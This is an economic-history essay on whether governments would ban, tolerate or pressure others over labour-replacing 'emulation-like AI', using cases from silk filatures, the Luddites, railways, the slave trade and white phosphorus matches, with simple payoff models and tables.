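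Competition doesn't always lead to adoption. In a chapter of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008), the historian Francesca Trivellato describes how Venetian producers moved into silk and other luxuries as Dutch and English wool took their markets. Venice had about 1,800 silk looms in 1605 and 2,600 to 2,700 in the 1680s and 1690s, although the number fell below 1,000 by the 1770s. Trivellato also finds that guild members disagreed about labour-saving machines, which merchants usually wanted and skilled artisans usually did not. In the same volume's chapter on the ribbon loom, Ulrich Pfister adds that guilds trained the skilled workers without whom the loom could not have spread, even where guild members resisted it.

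### Why a ruler might side with the losers

Guilds could ask for a ban, but only someone with political power could grant it. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that a powerful group may block a profitable technology because it fears losing power. A group whose power was secure would get richer by permitting the technology and taxing the proceeds than by banning it. The people who get rich from the technology can promise to keep paying the old rulers, but nobody can hold them to that promise once the old rulers have lost office. A ruler who foresees this commitment problem may prefer to stay in charge of a poorer country.

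They illustrate this with a ruler who also owns the old industry. With the letters simplified, the ruler blocks the new technology if

(q − s)R + P − sX > C.

Here *q* is the ruler's chance of staying in power after blocking, and *s* is the chance after permitting. *R* is the income that comes with office, *P* the profit from the old industry, *X* the tax the ruler could collect from the new one, and *C* the cost of blocking. Suppose *R* is 100, *P* is 10, *X* is 15, *C* is 5 and *q* is 90 per cent. If *s* is also 90 per cent, the left-hand side is −3.5 and the ruler permits. If *s* is 80 per cent, the left-hand side rises to 8 and the ruler blocks. The ruler would lose the same profit of 10 by permitting in either case, so the decision changes only because permitting raises the risk of losing office.

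Acemoglu and Robinson's later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), adds citizens who can replace a ruler. A technology multiplies output by α. A ruler who permits it stays in power with probability ½ + µ, where µ is the incumbent's advantage over challengers. A ruler who blocks it stays in power with probability ½ + γµ − (α − 1). A high γ means the ruler is much safer under the old order, and α − 1 is the citizens' punishment for withholding growth. Permitting the technology also makes office worth α times as much, so the ruler compares α times the first probability with the second. The table uses invented values, with α = 1.1 and γ = 3, and caps probabilities at 100 per cent.

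| Incumbent's advantage (µ) | Survival if the ruler permits | The same, times 1.1 | Survival if the ruler blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.605 | 55% | Permit |
| 0.10 | 60% | 0.66 | 70% | Block |
| 0.50 | 100% | 1.1 | 100% | Permit |

A weak ruler permits the technology because citizens would otherwise remove him, and a fully secure ruler permits it because it cannot threaten his power. The ruler in the middle row blocks it because he has substantial power and fears losing it.

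A foreign threat can change the ruler's mind. Suppose a stronger neighbour may invade, and the ruler has a 50 per cent chance of holding out if he blocks the technology and 55 per cent if he permits it, because output is 10 per cent higher. Permitting is now worth 0.66 × 0.55, or 0.363, and blocking 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.35, so he permits. The margin is small, and with µ at 0.15 he would still block. A foreign threat makes blocking riskier, but a ruler who fears his own subjects more may still block.

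In this version of the model, no ruler would block a technology that at least doubles output. A ruler who permits it has at least an even chance of keeping an office worth twice as much, which is at least as good as keeping the old office for certain. Emulation-like AI would be productive enough, since the income left for people rose 2.6-fold in the example of the wage earner and the shareholder. But the result assumes that the ruler's chance is at least even, and a ruler who expects a revolution would put it lower. It also assumes that office brings in only taxes on output. When Acemoglu and Robinson add income that does not grow with the technology, such as the rents of feudal landlords, blocking becomes more attractive again.

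Their main evidence is the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and the German states 5,856, while the Habsburg empire had 1,357 and Russia 501. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russian officials worried that railways would help rebellious workers move around. Defeat in the Crimean War convinced Alexander II that backwardness left Russia open to attack, and he began to build railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. The revolution of 1905 suggests that the officials' fears were reasonable. Industrialisation also hurt British landowners, notably when Parliament repealed the grain tariffs in 1846, but they kept control of the House of Lords and did not try to stop it.

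Acemoglu and Robinson call these readings speculative, and the main difficulty is that nobody has measured how secure each ruling class felt. In their account, Britain's landowners felt safer than the tsar, who had no parliament to contend with, but someone who knew only the two constitutions might well have guessed the opposite. This makes the theory easier to use for explaining what a government did than for predicting what it will do.

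### Steam silk-reeling in Guangdong

Silk reeling means unwinding the thread from cocoons softened in hot water. Households in the Pearl River Delta did this by hand until the 1870s, when Chen Qiyuan, a merchant who had done business in Vietnam, opened a filature (a reeling factory) in his home village in Nanhai county. Steam heated the basins evenly, and the thread was more regular and sold well to foreign buyers. By 1881 the county had about ten filatures, and most of their workers were women.

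The people who attacked the filatures were mostly silk weavers, not the workers the machines replaced. The weavers used hand-reeled thread, while the filatures bought up the cocoons needed to make it and exported their own output. When cocoons ran short in 1881, weavers who could not get thread wrecked one of the filatures, and several people died in the fighting. A machine can therefore hurt people it doesn't replace by consuming something they need. Emulation-like AI could similarly hurt people who need electricity or chips for something else.

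The county magistrate, Xu Gengbi, closed all the filatures in response. He argued that they enriched a few owners at the expense of many poor people, that men and women worked in them side by side, and that private individuals had no right to install machinery without official permission. He was clearly also concerned with keeping order. His reasons do not seem to have included foreign competition, even though Japan's government had opened a model filature at Tomioka in 1872 and the two countries sold silk to the same buyers.

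Political-loser theory fits this case only loosely. A few filatures did not threaten the dynasty. But a riot could damage the magistrate's career, and most of the export profits went to other people, so he had good reason to keep the peace. A provincial governor responsible for the whole region's revenue might have decided differently, and the provincial authorities did later come to see the filatures as a source of exports.

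Chen moved his works to Portuguese-administered Macau, roughly 100 kilometres away, and returned to Nanhai about three years later, once the ban had lapsed. By then the industry was growing fast in neighbouring Shunde county, where Xu's order had no force and wealthy local families were investing in filatures. Within about 15 years of the riot, Guangdong had dozens of filatures, and steam-reeled silk made up most of Canton's raw silk exports.

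Leakage here took months rather than decades, and it went both to a foreign enclave and to the county next door. The move to the next county mattered more in the long run. A three-year closure in one county is unlikely to explain why Japan overtook China as an exporter of raw silk around 1909.

### Britain and the Luddites

English workers were breaking machines long before the Luddites. In August 1675, London weavers attacked ribbon looms over four days. They destroyed at least 85 looms belonging to 24 owners, according to a history that the blog Philobiblon quotes in *The early industrial revolution*. Ribbon looms remained in use after the riots, and by the mid-eighteenth century, tape and ribbon makers in and around Manchester were using more than a thousand of them.

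The Luddites broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1816. They were a more varied group than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest in describing them as skilled weavers whom mechanisation threw out of work. In Nottinghamshire many were stocking knitters, who had worked on frames all their lives and objected to low pay and shoddy goods. In Yorkshire they were croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears and did face replacement by a machine.

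The government stationed about 12,000 troops in the affected counties. Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death in 1812, and 17 men were hanged at York the following January. The machines kept spreading. In 1817 the croppers told Parliament that of 3,378 men in their trade, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. Nobody compensated them, and most could not vote.

In 1812 the government was mainly concerned with property and order, because Britain was at war with France and ministers feared a revolution at home. Fear of foreign competitors is clearer in 1779, after crowds destroyed cotton machinery in Lancashire. The county's magistrates made the same argument that Hanson made about uploads more than two centuries later. They resolved that wrecking machines in one county would only move them to another, and that if Parliament banned them throughout Britain,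 foreign countries would adopt them and British trade would suffer.

Parliament was worried enough about the same danger to prohibit skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and to restrict exports of machinery until 1843. British officials evidently believed that a machine's advantage depended on who else had it. But that belief may not have determined how they treated the Luddites. Mill owners had more friends in Parliament than croppers did, so the government might have sent the soldiers even if Britain had had no foreign rivals.

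### From one trade to most jobs

These cases show that a ban works less well when the product is easy to carry and a nearby jurisdiction allows the machine. They don't show how much less well, because nobody knows how many ribbons Germany would have woven without the bans. They may also make bans in general look less effective than they were, since a machine that a government suppressed completely would have left historians little evidence.

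A government would find it much easier to locate emulation-like AI than ribbon looms, but far harder to stop its products at the border. A good carpenter could build a loom from a plan and hide it in a cottage, whereas large AI systems need specialised chips and a great deal of power. A customs officer could open a crate and inspect the ribbon, although he might not be able to tell which loom had woven it. A contract sent as a file need never pass through customs.

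The bans also lasted a long time, at least on paper. Sixty-four years passed between the first imperial edict and Prussia's permission, and 80 before Saxony's. A weaver who was 20 in 1685 could have worked until old age without competing with a legal ribbon loom in his own town. Whether that helped him depended on how many of Basel's ribbons reached his customers, and Basel did not compensate him for the sales he lost. Delay may still be worthwhile for workers even if the machine is eventually adopted. A 20-year ban on emulation-like AI would allow many of today's older workers to reach retirement before it ended.

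Younger workers would need other work to go to. When the loom took over ribbon weaving, a weaver's children could learn another trade. The loom also still needed someone to work it, so a town that won new customers could end up employing more weavers. With emulation-like AI, new customers would be served by more copies of the AI, and workers in other trades would face copies too. The mechanism that leads guilds to give way in Desmet, Greif and Parente's model therefore offers wage earners very little, although shareholders would still find it persuasive.

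Politics would be different too, because ribbon weavers and croppers were small minorities, whereas people who live mainly from wages are a majority in most democracies. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, a majority that expects to keep its power should permit the software and tax it. But workers have power partly because employers, armies and tax offices need them, and the software would reduce that need. If voters expect to have less influence later, they have reason to distrust a promise of future transfers and to demand a ban while they can still get one.

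A ban on emulation-like AI would harm a country far more than a ban on ribbon looms. Prussia could do without the loom for decades because ribbons don't matter in war. Russia's rulers held back railways for their own security and changed course after one defeat. Emulation-like AI could design weapons and run factories, so a government that bans it would be closer to Russia's position than Prussia's.

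## When would other countries copy, tolerate or try to stop a permitting country?

A government whose neighbour permits emulation-like AI can permit it too, tolerate the neighbour's decision or try to reverse it. In a simple model of this choice, let *L* be the country's loss if the neighbour goes ahead, and *T* any compensation the neighbour pays. Trying to stop the neighbour, by whatever means, costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*. A country that tries forfeits the compensation.

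Tolerating the neighbour is worth T − L. Attempting prevention costs *C* for certain and leaves the country with its loss if the attempt fails, so it is worth −C − (1 − p)L. Prevention therefore beats tolerance only when

pL > C + T.

Suppose a government would lose 10 if its neighbour permitted labour-replacing AI, and trying to stop the neighbour would cost 3 and have a 50 per cent chance of success. Without compensation, tolerance is worth −10 and prevention −8, so the government tries to stop its neighbour. The attempt saves 5 on average but costs 3, which leaves the government only 2 better off than tolerance would. Any compensation above 2 is therefore enough for it to stand aside, even though the loss is 10. Compensation of 3, for example, raises the value of tolerance to −7.

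Copying recovers part of a country's loss but harms its own wage earners. If a country that copies late recovers 8 of the 10 it lost, and its government counts the harm to wage earners as 3, copying is worth −5 (−10 + 8 − 3). If those wage earners are well organised and the government counts the harm as 7, copying is worth −9. The table includes no compensation for a country that copies.

| | Tolerate | Attempt prevention | Copy, weak losers at home | Copy, strong losers at home |
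|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −10 | −8 | −5 | −9 |
| Compensation of 3 | −7 | −8 | −5 | −9 |

A government that faces only weak opposition at home copies its neighbour whether the neighbour pays nothing or pays 3. A government that faces strong opposition tries to stop the neighbour if the neighbour pays nothing, but tolerates it if it pays 3.

Attempts at prevention should therefore come mainly from countries that can put pressure on their neighbour but cannot easily copy it. Few countries fit this description, because one with the technology, money or arms to threaten its neighbour could often build the AI itself. The exceptions are countries whose voters reject copying, and rivals so far behind that copying would recover little. If copying recovers only 2 of the 10 lost and the harm at home counts as 3, copying is worth −11, which is worse than doing nothing.

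A poor country may lose a great deal and be offered nothing. If it loses 20 but has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping its neighbour, an attempt saves 1 on average and costs 3. It will therefore tolerate the loss, and a permitting country that pays only to avoid trouble has no reason to compensate it. Weak countries might do better by acting together. If four countries each lose 5, and an attempt costing 3 has a 50 per cent chance of success, each would save only 2.5 on average, so none would act alone. Jointly they would save 10, but each would prefer that the others bear the cost.

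Throughout, *L* is the loss as the government counts it. A government with a high tolerance for losers may count only a fraction of a lawyer's lost income. A general staff may count a shift in military power as a far larger loss than its monetary value.

### Why fast growth weakens a threat

The permitting country weighs its gain, *G*, against the damage a foreign government threatens, *D*, and the chance, *q*, that this government carries out the threat. It yields only if qD > G. If the gain is 10 and the threatened damage is 15, the country yields only if it thinks the threat is more than two thirds likely to be carried out. It must also believe that the punishment will stop if it yields.

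Trade penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, which makes the threat less believable. If the permitting country refuses to yield, the other government has to decide again whether to act. Suppose penalties would cost that government's country 3 and save it 10 if they worked. With a 50 per cent chance of success before the AI copies are in use, the expected saving is 5, which exceeds the cost. If the chance falls to 20 per cent once they are in use, the expected saving is only 2, and a sensible government would drop the matter. The permitting country therefore has good reason to put the copies into use quickly.

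Growth makes this worse for the threatening country. A trade penalty typically lowers output once, whereas the gains from faster growth compound. Suppose the permitting country would grow by 3 per cent a year without the copies, and penalties lower its output by a fixed share without slowing its growth. The table shows how long its output would take to overtake what it would have been had the country yielded.

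| Growth with the copies | Penalties cost 10% of output | Penalties cost 30% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 3.7 years | 12.4 years |
| 20% a year | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| Doubles every year | 2 months | 6 months |

Even a 10 per cent loss would be hard to inflict on the largest economies. In the data used in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), exports make up 10.7 per cent of output in the United States and 16.6 per cent in China. If foreigners stopped buying, some of the workers and machines that produce those exports could serve customers at home. Low-income countries would be far easier to threaten, since exports make up 32.8 per cent of their output.

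Threats become effective again if they can reduce the growth rate itself. Suppose the economy that grew by 20 per cent a year through investment loses access to foreign chips. If the yearly return on each dollar invested falls from 50 cents to 7.5 cents, growth drops back to 3 per cent. Any further penalty then leaves the country permanently poorer than if it had given in. A country that imports its gas or power equipment could also be vulnerable. So could a small country that runs AI copies mainly to serve foreign clients, since it would have little use for more copies without those clients.

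Few governments control enough chipmaking to pressure others. According to the IMF paper, the United States and its partners have extensive chipmaking capacity, as does China. If one of these countries permitted labour-replacing AI, it could probably ignore most trade threats, unless they came from its own suppliers.

### Which countries would lose?

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how automation can make an entire country poorer while the world gets richer. In their model, world output is

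Y = K^α L^(1 − α),

where *K* is capital, including the skills of trained workers, and *L* (here only) is the world's supply of raw labour. A poor country owns no capital and lives by exporting goods made with raw labour, so its income per worker is the world wage, (1 − α)Y/L.

Automation raises α, so production relies more on capital and less on labour. Firms adopt it when the world has more than one unit of capital per worker, in the model's units, because automation then raises output. But labour receives a smaller share of that output. For a small increase in α, the wage falls unless capital per worker exceeds e^(1/(1 − α)), or about 4.5 units when α is one third.

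Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker and α, capital's share of income, rises from one third to one half. Output rises by 12 per cent and the wage falls by 16 per cent, so the poor country loses about a sixth of its income. With ten units per worker, the wage would instead rise by 10 per cent, because labour would be scarce enough for the extra output to outweigh labour's smaller share of it.

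Countries that own some capital receive part of the gain. If the world average is two units of capital per worker and α is one third, a small step in automation harms a country only if its capital per worker is below about 44 per cent of that average. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that some countries, such as China, have changed enough to be among the winners.

In the longer run, higher profits attract investment, and the extra capital may raise wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz show that this recovery can fail when land or natural resources are scarce. In the case closest to emulation-like AI, where machines can replace workers completely, the cost of the machines sets the wage, and the owners of natural resources collect the long-run gain. A country that exports rare earths might then do well even if its workers don't, while an oil exporter could lose if AI helps its customers use less oil.

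Forecasts for the next decade are much milder. The IMF paper simulates ten years of AI adoption under high and low assumptions about productivity.

| Gain in output after ten years | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains in the simulation. In the high case, the American economy ends up less than 2 per cent larger relative to China's than it would otherwise have been, which seems too small a difference to justify a confrontation. But the simulation leaves out the replacement of workers, which is what makes the poor country lose in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. It is therefore better evidence about AI that helps people work than about emulation-like AI.

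At an IMF workshop in December 2025, about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed AI that could do a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report that participants expected poorer countries to gain, but less than rich ones. Robots could bring factories back to rich countries and undermine export-based growth in poorer ones. Fewer people would move from poor to rich countries for work, which would presumably also reduce the money migrants send home.

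*AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), similarly concludes that unmanaged AI could widen the gap between richer and poorer countries, which has narrowed for much of the past half-century. It also reports that jobs held by women are nearly twice as exposed to automation as those held by men. These are judgements about what might happen, and neither the workshop nor UNDP estimates the loss from full replacement of workers.

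Domestic opposition may nevertheless be strongest in rich countries. The IMF working paper puts the share of jobs highly exposed to AI at up to 60 per cent in advanced economies, 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Barhoumi and colleagues note that advanced economies could therefore face more political resistance. In the payoff model, this lowers the payoff from copying for the countries best able to copy. Poor countries have a smaller share of exposed jobs, but they could lose export earnings even if nobody there used the software.

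### Who would pay whom?

In the example of the wage earner and the shareholder, shareholders gain a total of $20 million and wage earners at home lose $4 million. If workers abroad lose another $4 million, the shareholders could cover both losses with 40 per cent of their gain. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that governments could tax such gains with little harm to the economy, because the owners of capital did nothing extra to earn them.

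The obstacle to compensating people abroad is political. A Pareto improvement, in which some people gain and nobody loses, would require winners in one country to pay losers in another. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no global system exists to make those transfers, and that governments are mainly concerned with their own citizens. Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a universal basic income that covered everyone in the world, but existing proposals tend to cover only a single country.

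When Hanson proposed taxing uploads to compensate the losers, he admitted that the losers would be hard to identify and that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone. The bioethicist James Hughes later accused him of describing an elitist future and dismissing redistribution. In a 2006 email debate, the two disagreed about how much detail a commitment to equality needs. Hughes wanted transfers from rich to poor, including some form of basic income. Hanson replied that he wasn't against redistribution but wanted to know who would pay and who would receive.

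His question was fair in a world of uploads, where each copy might be very poor even though the copies together were rich. A tax on copies to support humans would then take from poor individuals and give to relatively rich ones. The problem mostly goes away with trained AI, because the government can tax its owners. It is still hard to decide which foreigners should receive the money. A garment worker in Bangladesh may lose her job to a robot in Ohio, a cheaper factory in Vietnam or a change in fashion, and a compensation fund would have to distinguish between these causes or pay everyone.

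Hanson also observed that people seem less concerned about inequality between nations than about the smaller inequalities within them. If he is right, voters who would support payments to their own country's programmers might refuse to pay another country's.

Evasion limits how much a tax on copies can raise. In an example Hanson gave Hughes, a copy's hardware costs $1 a year but regulation raises its legal wage to $100. A firm that needs 10,000 workers could cut its annual costs from $1 million to $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. Both agreed that global governance would be needed to prevent "free wage zones". A tax of $99 per copy would create the same incentive to cheat, and firms could also move the copies to a permitting country with a lower rate.

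Other proposals tax or share profits instead:

- Korinek and Stiglitz discuss a global tax system that would divide a multinational's worldwide profits among countries by a formula. A formula based on sales would be hard to manipulate but might disadvantage developing countries. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, against close to 5 per cent in many low-income countries. A garment exporter that buys little AI would therefore receive little tax, however many jobs it lost.

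- Under the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a firm pledges 20 per cent of its profits above 1 per cent of that. If it earned $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $360 billion, or about $45 for each person in the world. That could matter to a family living on a few dollars a day, but it would not reassure a rival's defence ministry.

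- *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers sharing computing power and access to AI systems as well as money. This could make copying easier for the recipient and narrow the gap in strength between the two countries. It would do less for the recipient's wage earners, who might face copies sooner.

### Why might foreigners distrust a promise to pay?

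A permitting country could offer to pay another country out of its future growth, when paying would be easy, but by then it might have no reason to pay. In the payoff model, the other country at first has an even chance of stopping the permitting country, which must therefore offer it more than 2. Ten years later, that chance might be 10 per cent. An attempt would then save the other country 1 on average and cost it 3, so it would have to accept the loss even if the payments stopped.

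A government that foresees this will discount the promise. If it sees a 60 per cent chance of payment, a promise of 3 is worth only 1.8. That is less than the 2 needed to make tolerance attractive, so the government attempts prevention now. If the permitting country's gain is large enough, this is a commitment problem, because both countries would be better off with a reliable payment of 3.

If the permitting country paid in advance, the recipient wouldn't have to trust it to pay later, but the recipient could take the money and attempt prevention anyway. Instalments discourage that, but they leave the permitting country free to stop paying. Shares in the AI firms would pay dividends without needing a legislature's approval each year, though the permitting country's courts and tax authorities would still have power over them. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central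 bank reserves in 2022, and other governments have surely noticed how vulnerable assets abroad can be.

A data centre in the recipient country, or a working copy of the software, is harder to take back. The permitting country may hesitate to provide either, because doing so would turn the recipient into a competitor. Even with both, the recipient would still depend on later deliveries, because chips wear out and software becomes outdated.

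Korinek and Stiglitz think that a backlash against globalisation in developing countries is quite possible and that rich countries would want to avoid it, which might lead them to keep paying. This gives some protection to countries whose customers or minerals the permitting country needs, but much less to a country whose only export was cheap labour. Korinek and Stiglitz also attribute the backlash in the United States and other rich countries partly to their failure to compensate their own losers from globalisation. A government with that record will have trouble convincing foreigners that it will pay them.

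### Can a country keep AI-made services out?

A country that cannot stop another from permitting labour-replacing AI may still try to keep out what the AI produces. If a human worker costs $25 an hour and an AI copy costs $5, a tariff would have to be 400 per cent to make them equally expensive. It would be difficult to collect that tariff on work that arrives as a file. Members of the World Trade Organization first agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and renewed that agreement repeatedly over the next 25 years.

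Taxing the buyer is more practical, because the buyer is within the taxing country's jurisdiction and keeps accounts. The HIRE Act, a bill US senator Bernie Moreno introduced in 2025, would put a 25 per cent tax on payments to foreign providers for services that benefit American consumers. The bill is aimed at outsourcing to people. If the tax were applied to AI, it would raise the price of the copy from $5 to only $6.25 an hour, so it would save few jobs that pay $25 an hour.

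Rules about who may do the work could have more effect. A bill that senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in the same year would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and let callers ask for a person in the United States. Professional licences already restrict some services similarly. If only a locally licensed lawyer may sign a contract, foreign software can draft it but cannot replace every lawyer, though one lawyer might still sign the work that ten used to write.

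All these barriers protect workers who sell to customers at home. They do nothing for a call centre in the Philippines whose callers are in Texas, and a tax like Moreno's would hurt it directly. The countries in Korinek and Stiglitz's model sell their labour abroad, so they have little to gain from closing their own markets. Barriers also raise costs for every domestic firm that buys the protected service, and those firms may then lose business to competitors in countries without such barriers.

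The permitting country may also retaliate. Korinek and Stiglitz note that governments have an incentive to protect their own technology giants because they share in the profits those firms earn worldwide. They write that when the European Union investigated Google, the United States treated the investigation as political and accused Europe of being anti-American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3 per cent tax on large technology firms' revenue from Canadian users, and Canada announced within days that it would drop the tax.

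Canada was in a weak position because it sends most of its exports to the United States. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend that developing countries set up a common competition authority, because many technology firms are worth more than a single country's annual output. The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI-made services. The EU and Switzerland together produce about 18 per cent of world output, by the IMF paper's figures. If their governments agreed on such a tax, they could probably keep it where Canada could not.

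## When has outside pressure made a country give up a profitable practice?

Canada dropped its tax on technology firms within days because it had far more to lose from a trade dispute than from giving up the revenue. Governments have also pressed each other to abandon practices that whole industries depended on, by means ranging from warships to cash. The table compares six such cases.

| Practice, and who was pressed | What they gave up | Who was harmed | Lever | Substitute | Leakage |
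|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade (Portugal, Spain, Brazil) | New labour for sugar and coffee plantations | Enslaved Africans | Naval force, payments | Poor: free workers cost more | Very heavy until 1850 |
| White phosphorus matches (Japan) | Part of an industry that earned 1% of exports | Match workers | Import bans | Good: safety matches | Exports continued until 1921 |
| Driftnets (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan) | One method of fishing | Sea life, other countries' fishers | Threat to bar fish imports | Fair: hooks and lines | Some illegal fishing |
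| CFCs (late joiners, such as China and India) | Cheap coolants and propellants | People everywhere | Trade bans, payments | Good within a few years | Smuggling, secret production |
| Soviet-designed reactors (Lithuania, Slovakia, Bulgaria) | In Lithuania, about 70% of electricity | Neighbours at risk from an accident | EU membership, payments | Costly: gas and imported power | Power imports from Russia |
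| Genetically modified (GM) crops (much of Africa) | Possible gains in yield | No proven victims | Fear of losing European buyers | Ordinary seed | Large harvests elsewhere |

In all six cases the target more or less gave way, so they can't show how often pressure works. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) judged about a third of economic sanctions since the First World War at least partly successful, and about half of those that sought only a modest change of policy. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition had counted as successes and accepted only five.

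### Warships against the slave trade

Britain was the largest slave trader in the world when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Its ships had carried 52 per cent of the people transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. For the next sixty years it tried to make other countries stop too. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year and that some 5,000 British people died in it, most of them from disease. For comparison, rich countries' development aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23 per cent of their income between 1975 and 1996.

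Only a small part of the money went on pressure, with ships, diplomacy and courts costing 0.05 per cent of national income a year. Most of the rest was business that Britain lost because it had stopped slave trading and its rivals had not, including 0.55 per cent from the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54 per cent from lower exports to the West Indies. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Hanson would expect a country that restricts uploads on its own to suffer in the same way. Britain could bear the loss because its power rested on industry and the navy, neither of which depended much on sugar.

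Slavers evaded Britain's campaign against the slave trade by sailing under whichever flag still protected them from search, often the American one. In peacetime the Royal Navy could not lawfully search a foreign merchant ship unless the ship's government had agreed. Britain therefore asked other countries for a mutual right of search, joint courts to try captured crews, and the power to seize ships that were equipped to carry slaves but had none aboard. Most governments promised to end the trade but refused these terms, which would have ended it. Between 1811 and 1850, slavers carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade.

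In its campaign against the slave trade, Britain treated weak countries differently from strong ones. It paid Spain £400,000 under a treaty of 1817. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1841 Britain claimed a right to check ships flying the American flag, but it backed down after fierce opposition. It also lost its search agreement with France in 1845, after French newspapers and voters turned against the agreement. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848 as part of its own revolution, and the United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war.

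Brazil is the clearest case of coercion. In 1826 it agreed to end its slave trade in exchange for British recognition of its independence, but slavers illegally landed at least 750,000 people there in the 1830s and 1840s, according to *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. In September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and this time enforced it.

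Historians disagree about how much the warships mattered. Bethell argued in 1970 that British pressure ended the trade. Others have pointed to yellow fever and to slaveholders' fear of revolt, and *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil* describes severe social tension in Brazil's cities as more captives arrived. Needell (2002) reviewed the evidence in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850* and questioned these newer explanations. The timing favours Bethell. Imports continued for 15 years after a major slave revolt frightened the city of Salvador in 1835, but the new law came about three months after the naval raids. Still, British ships could not have policed the whole coast indefinitely, so the trade surely could not have ended without Brazilian enforcement, as *Queirós Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the 1850 act, says.

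Brazil also gave up less than it might seem. Planters lost their supply of new captives but kept the people they already held, and slavery, which remained highly profitable there, lasted until 1888. Denmark gave up even less, because its slave trade was insignificant to its economy. The expectation of pressure was enough to make it the first European country to ban its trade, as its ministers expected Britain and France to abolish theirs and then press the smaller trading nations to follow.

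Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's willingness to pay for its campaign against slavery mainly to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after 1832, and the gap between the two main parties was often smaller than that. Many of these voters put the campaign above every other issue, and they also saw slavery as part of a corrupt order at home. A government that wanted to spend decades pressing other countries to forgo labour-replacing AI would need similarly determined supporters. It might find them among displaced workers, who, unlike the abolitionists, would have a direct interest in the outcome.

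### Shutting outsiders out of the market

Charles Hindley, a British MP who wanted a shorter factory day, told a royal commission that working conditions were as proper a subject for treaties as the slave trade. *Trade, investment and labour* (Zandvliet 2019) quotes him and describes the attempts that followed. Until about 1900, governments that wanted better labour standards abroad relied mostly on threats to their neighbours' trade. Governments also struck bargains. In 1904 France agreed to lower tariffs on Italian goods and treat Italian migrants fairly, and Italy agreed to enforce a set of labour standards for its own workers.

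White phosphorus matches were cheap and lit on any rough surface, but the fumes rotted the jawbones of the people who made them. Manufacturers already knew how to make safety matches, and in 1898 French chemists found a safer compound for strike-anywhere matches. Countries could therefore do without white phosphorus, but their governments worried that foreign firms would keep using it and undercut domestic ones.

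A 1905 draft treaty against white phosphorus matches would have taken effect only if Japan joined. Japan did not, and the following year seven European states signed the treaty in Berne without Japan. They agreed to ban the manufacture, import and sale of the matches. The import ban protected their own firms from cheaper competitors, and each new member closed another market to exporters in countries that had not joined.

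Japan's match industry depended on foreign customers. Japan was the world's largest exporter of matches, with 823,000 cases in 1912–13 against Sweden's 389,000. *Trademarks as “Global Merchants of Skill”* (da Silva Lopes and Tomita, 2022) found that it exported more than 70 per cent of its output on average between 1893 and 1919. Factories in Kobe made safety matches, while those in Osaka specialised in white phosphorus. Britain joined the treaty in December 1908, but the notice published by its foreign ministry (now the FCDO, 1909) covered only Great Britain and Ireland. India, one of Japan's two main markets, stayed open until it passed its own import ban. Osaka's sales began to fall after 1913, and its exports of white phosphorus matches ended in 1921. Some owners moved to Kobe and made safety matches instead, but many others could not modernise and went out of business.

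Ten countries had ratified the treaty banning white phosphorus in matches when the First World War began. In 1919 the new International Labour Organization recommended that all its members join, and the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) counted 13 more, including China, India and Japan. China had joined only in December 1923, with effect five years later, according to *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus in the manufacture* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

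The United States eliminated white phosphorus matches without joining the international ban. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss, 1994) describes a campaign in which nearly everyone concerned, including the manufacturers, favoured a ban, but no state wanted to act first. The Diamond Match Company gave up its patent on a safe substitute in 1911, and a year later Congress taxed the matches so heavily that they were no longer worth making. American states worried about competitors, as European countries did, but the federal government could set one rule for all the states.

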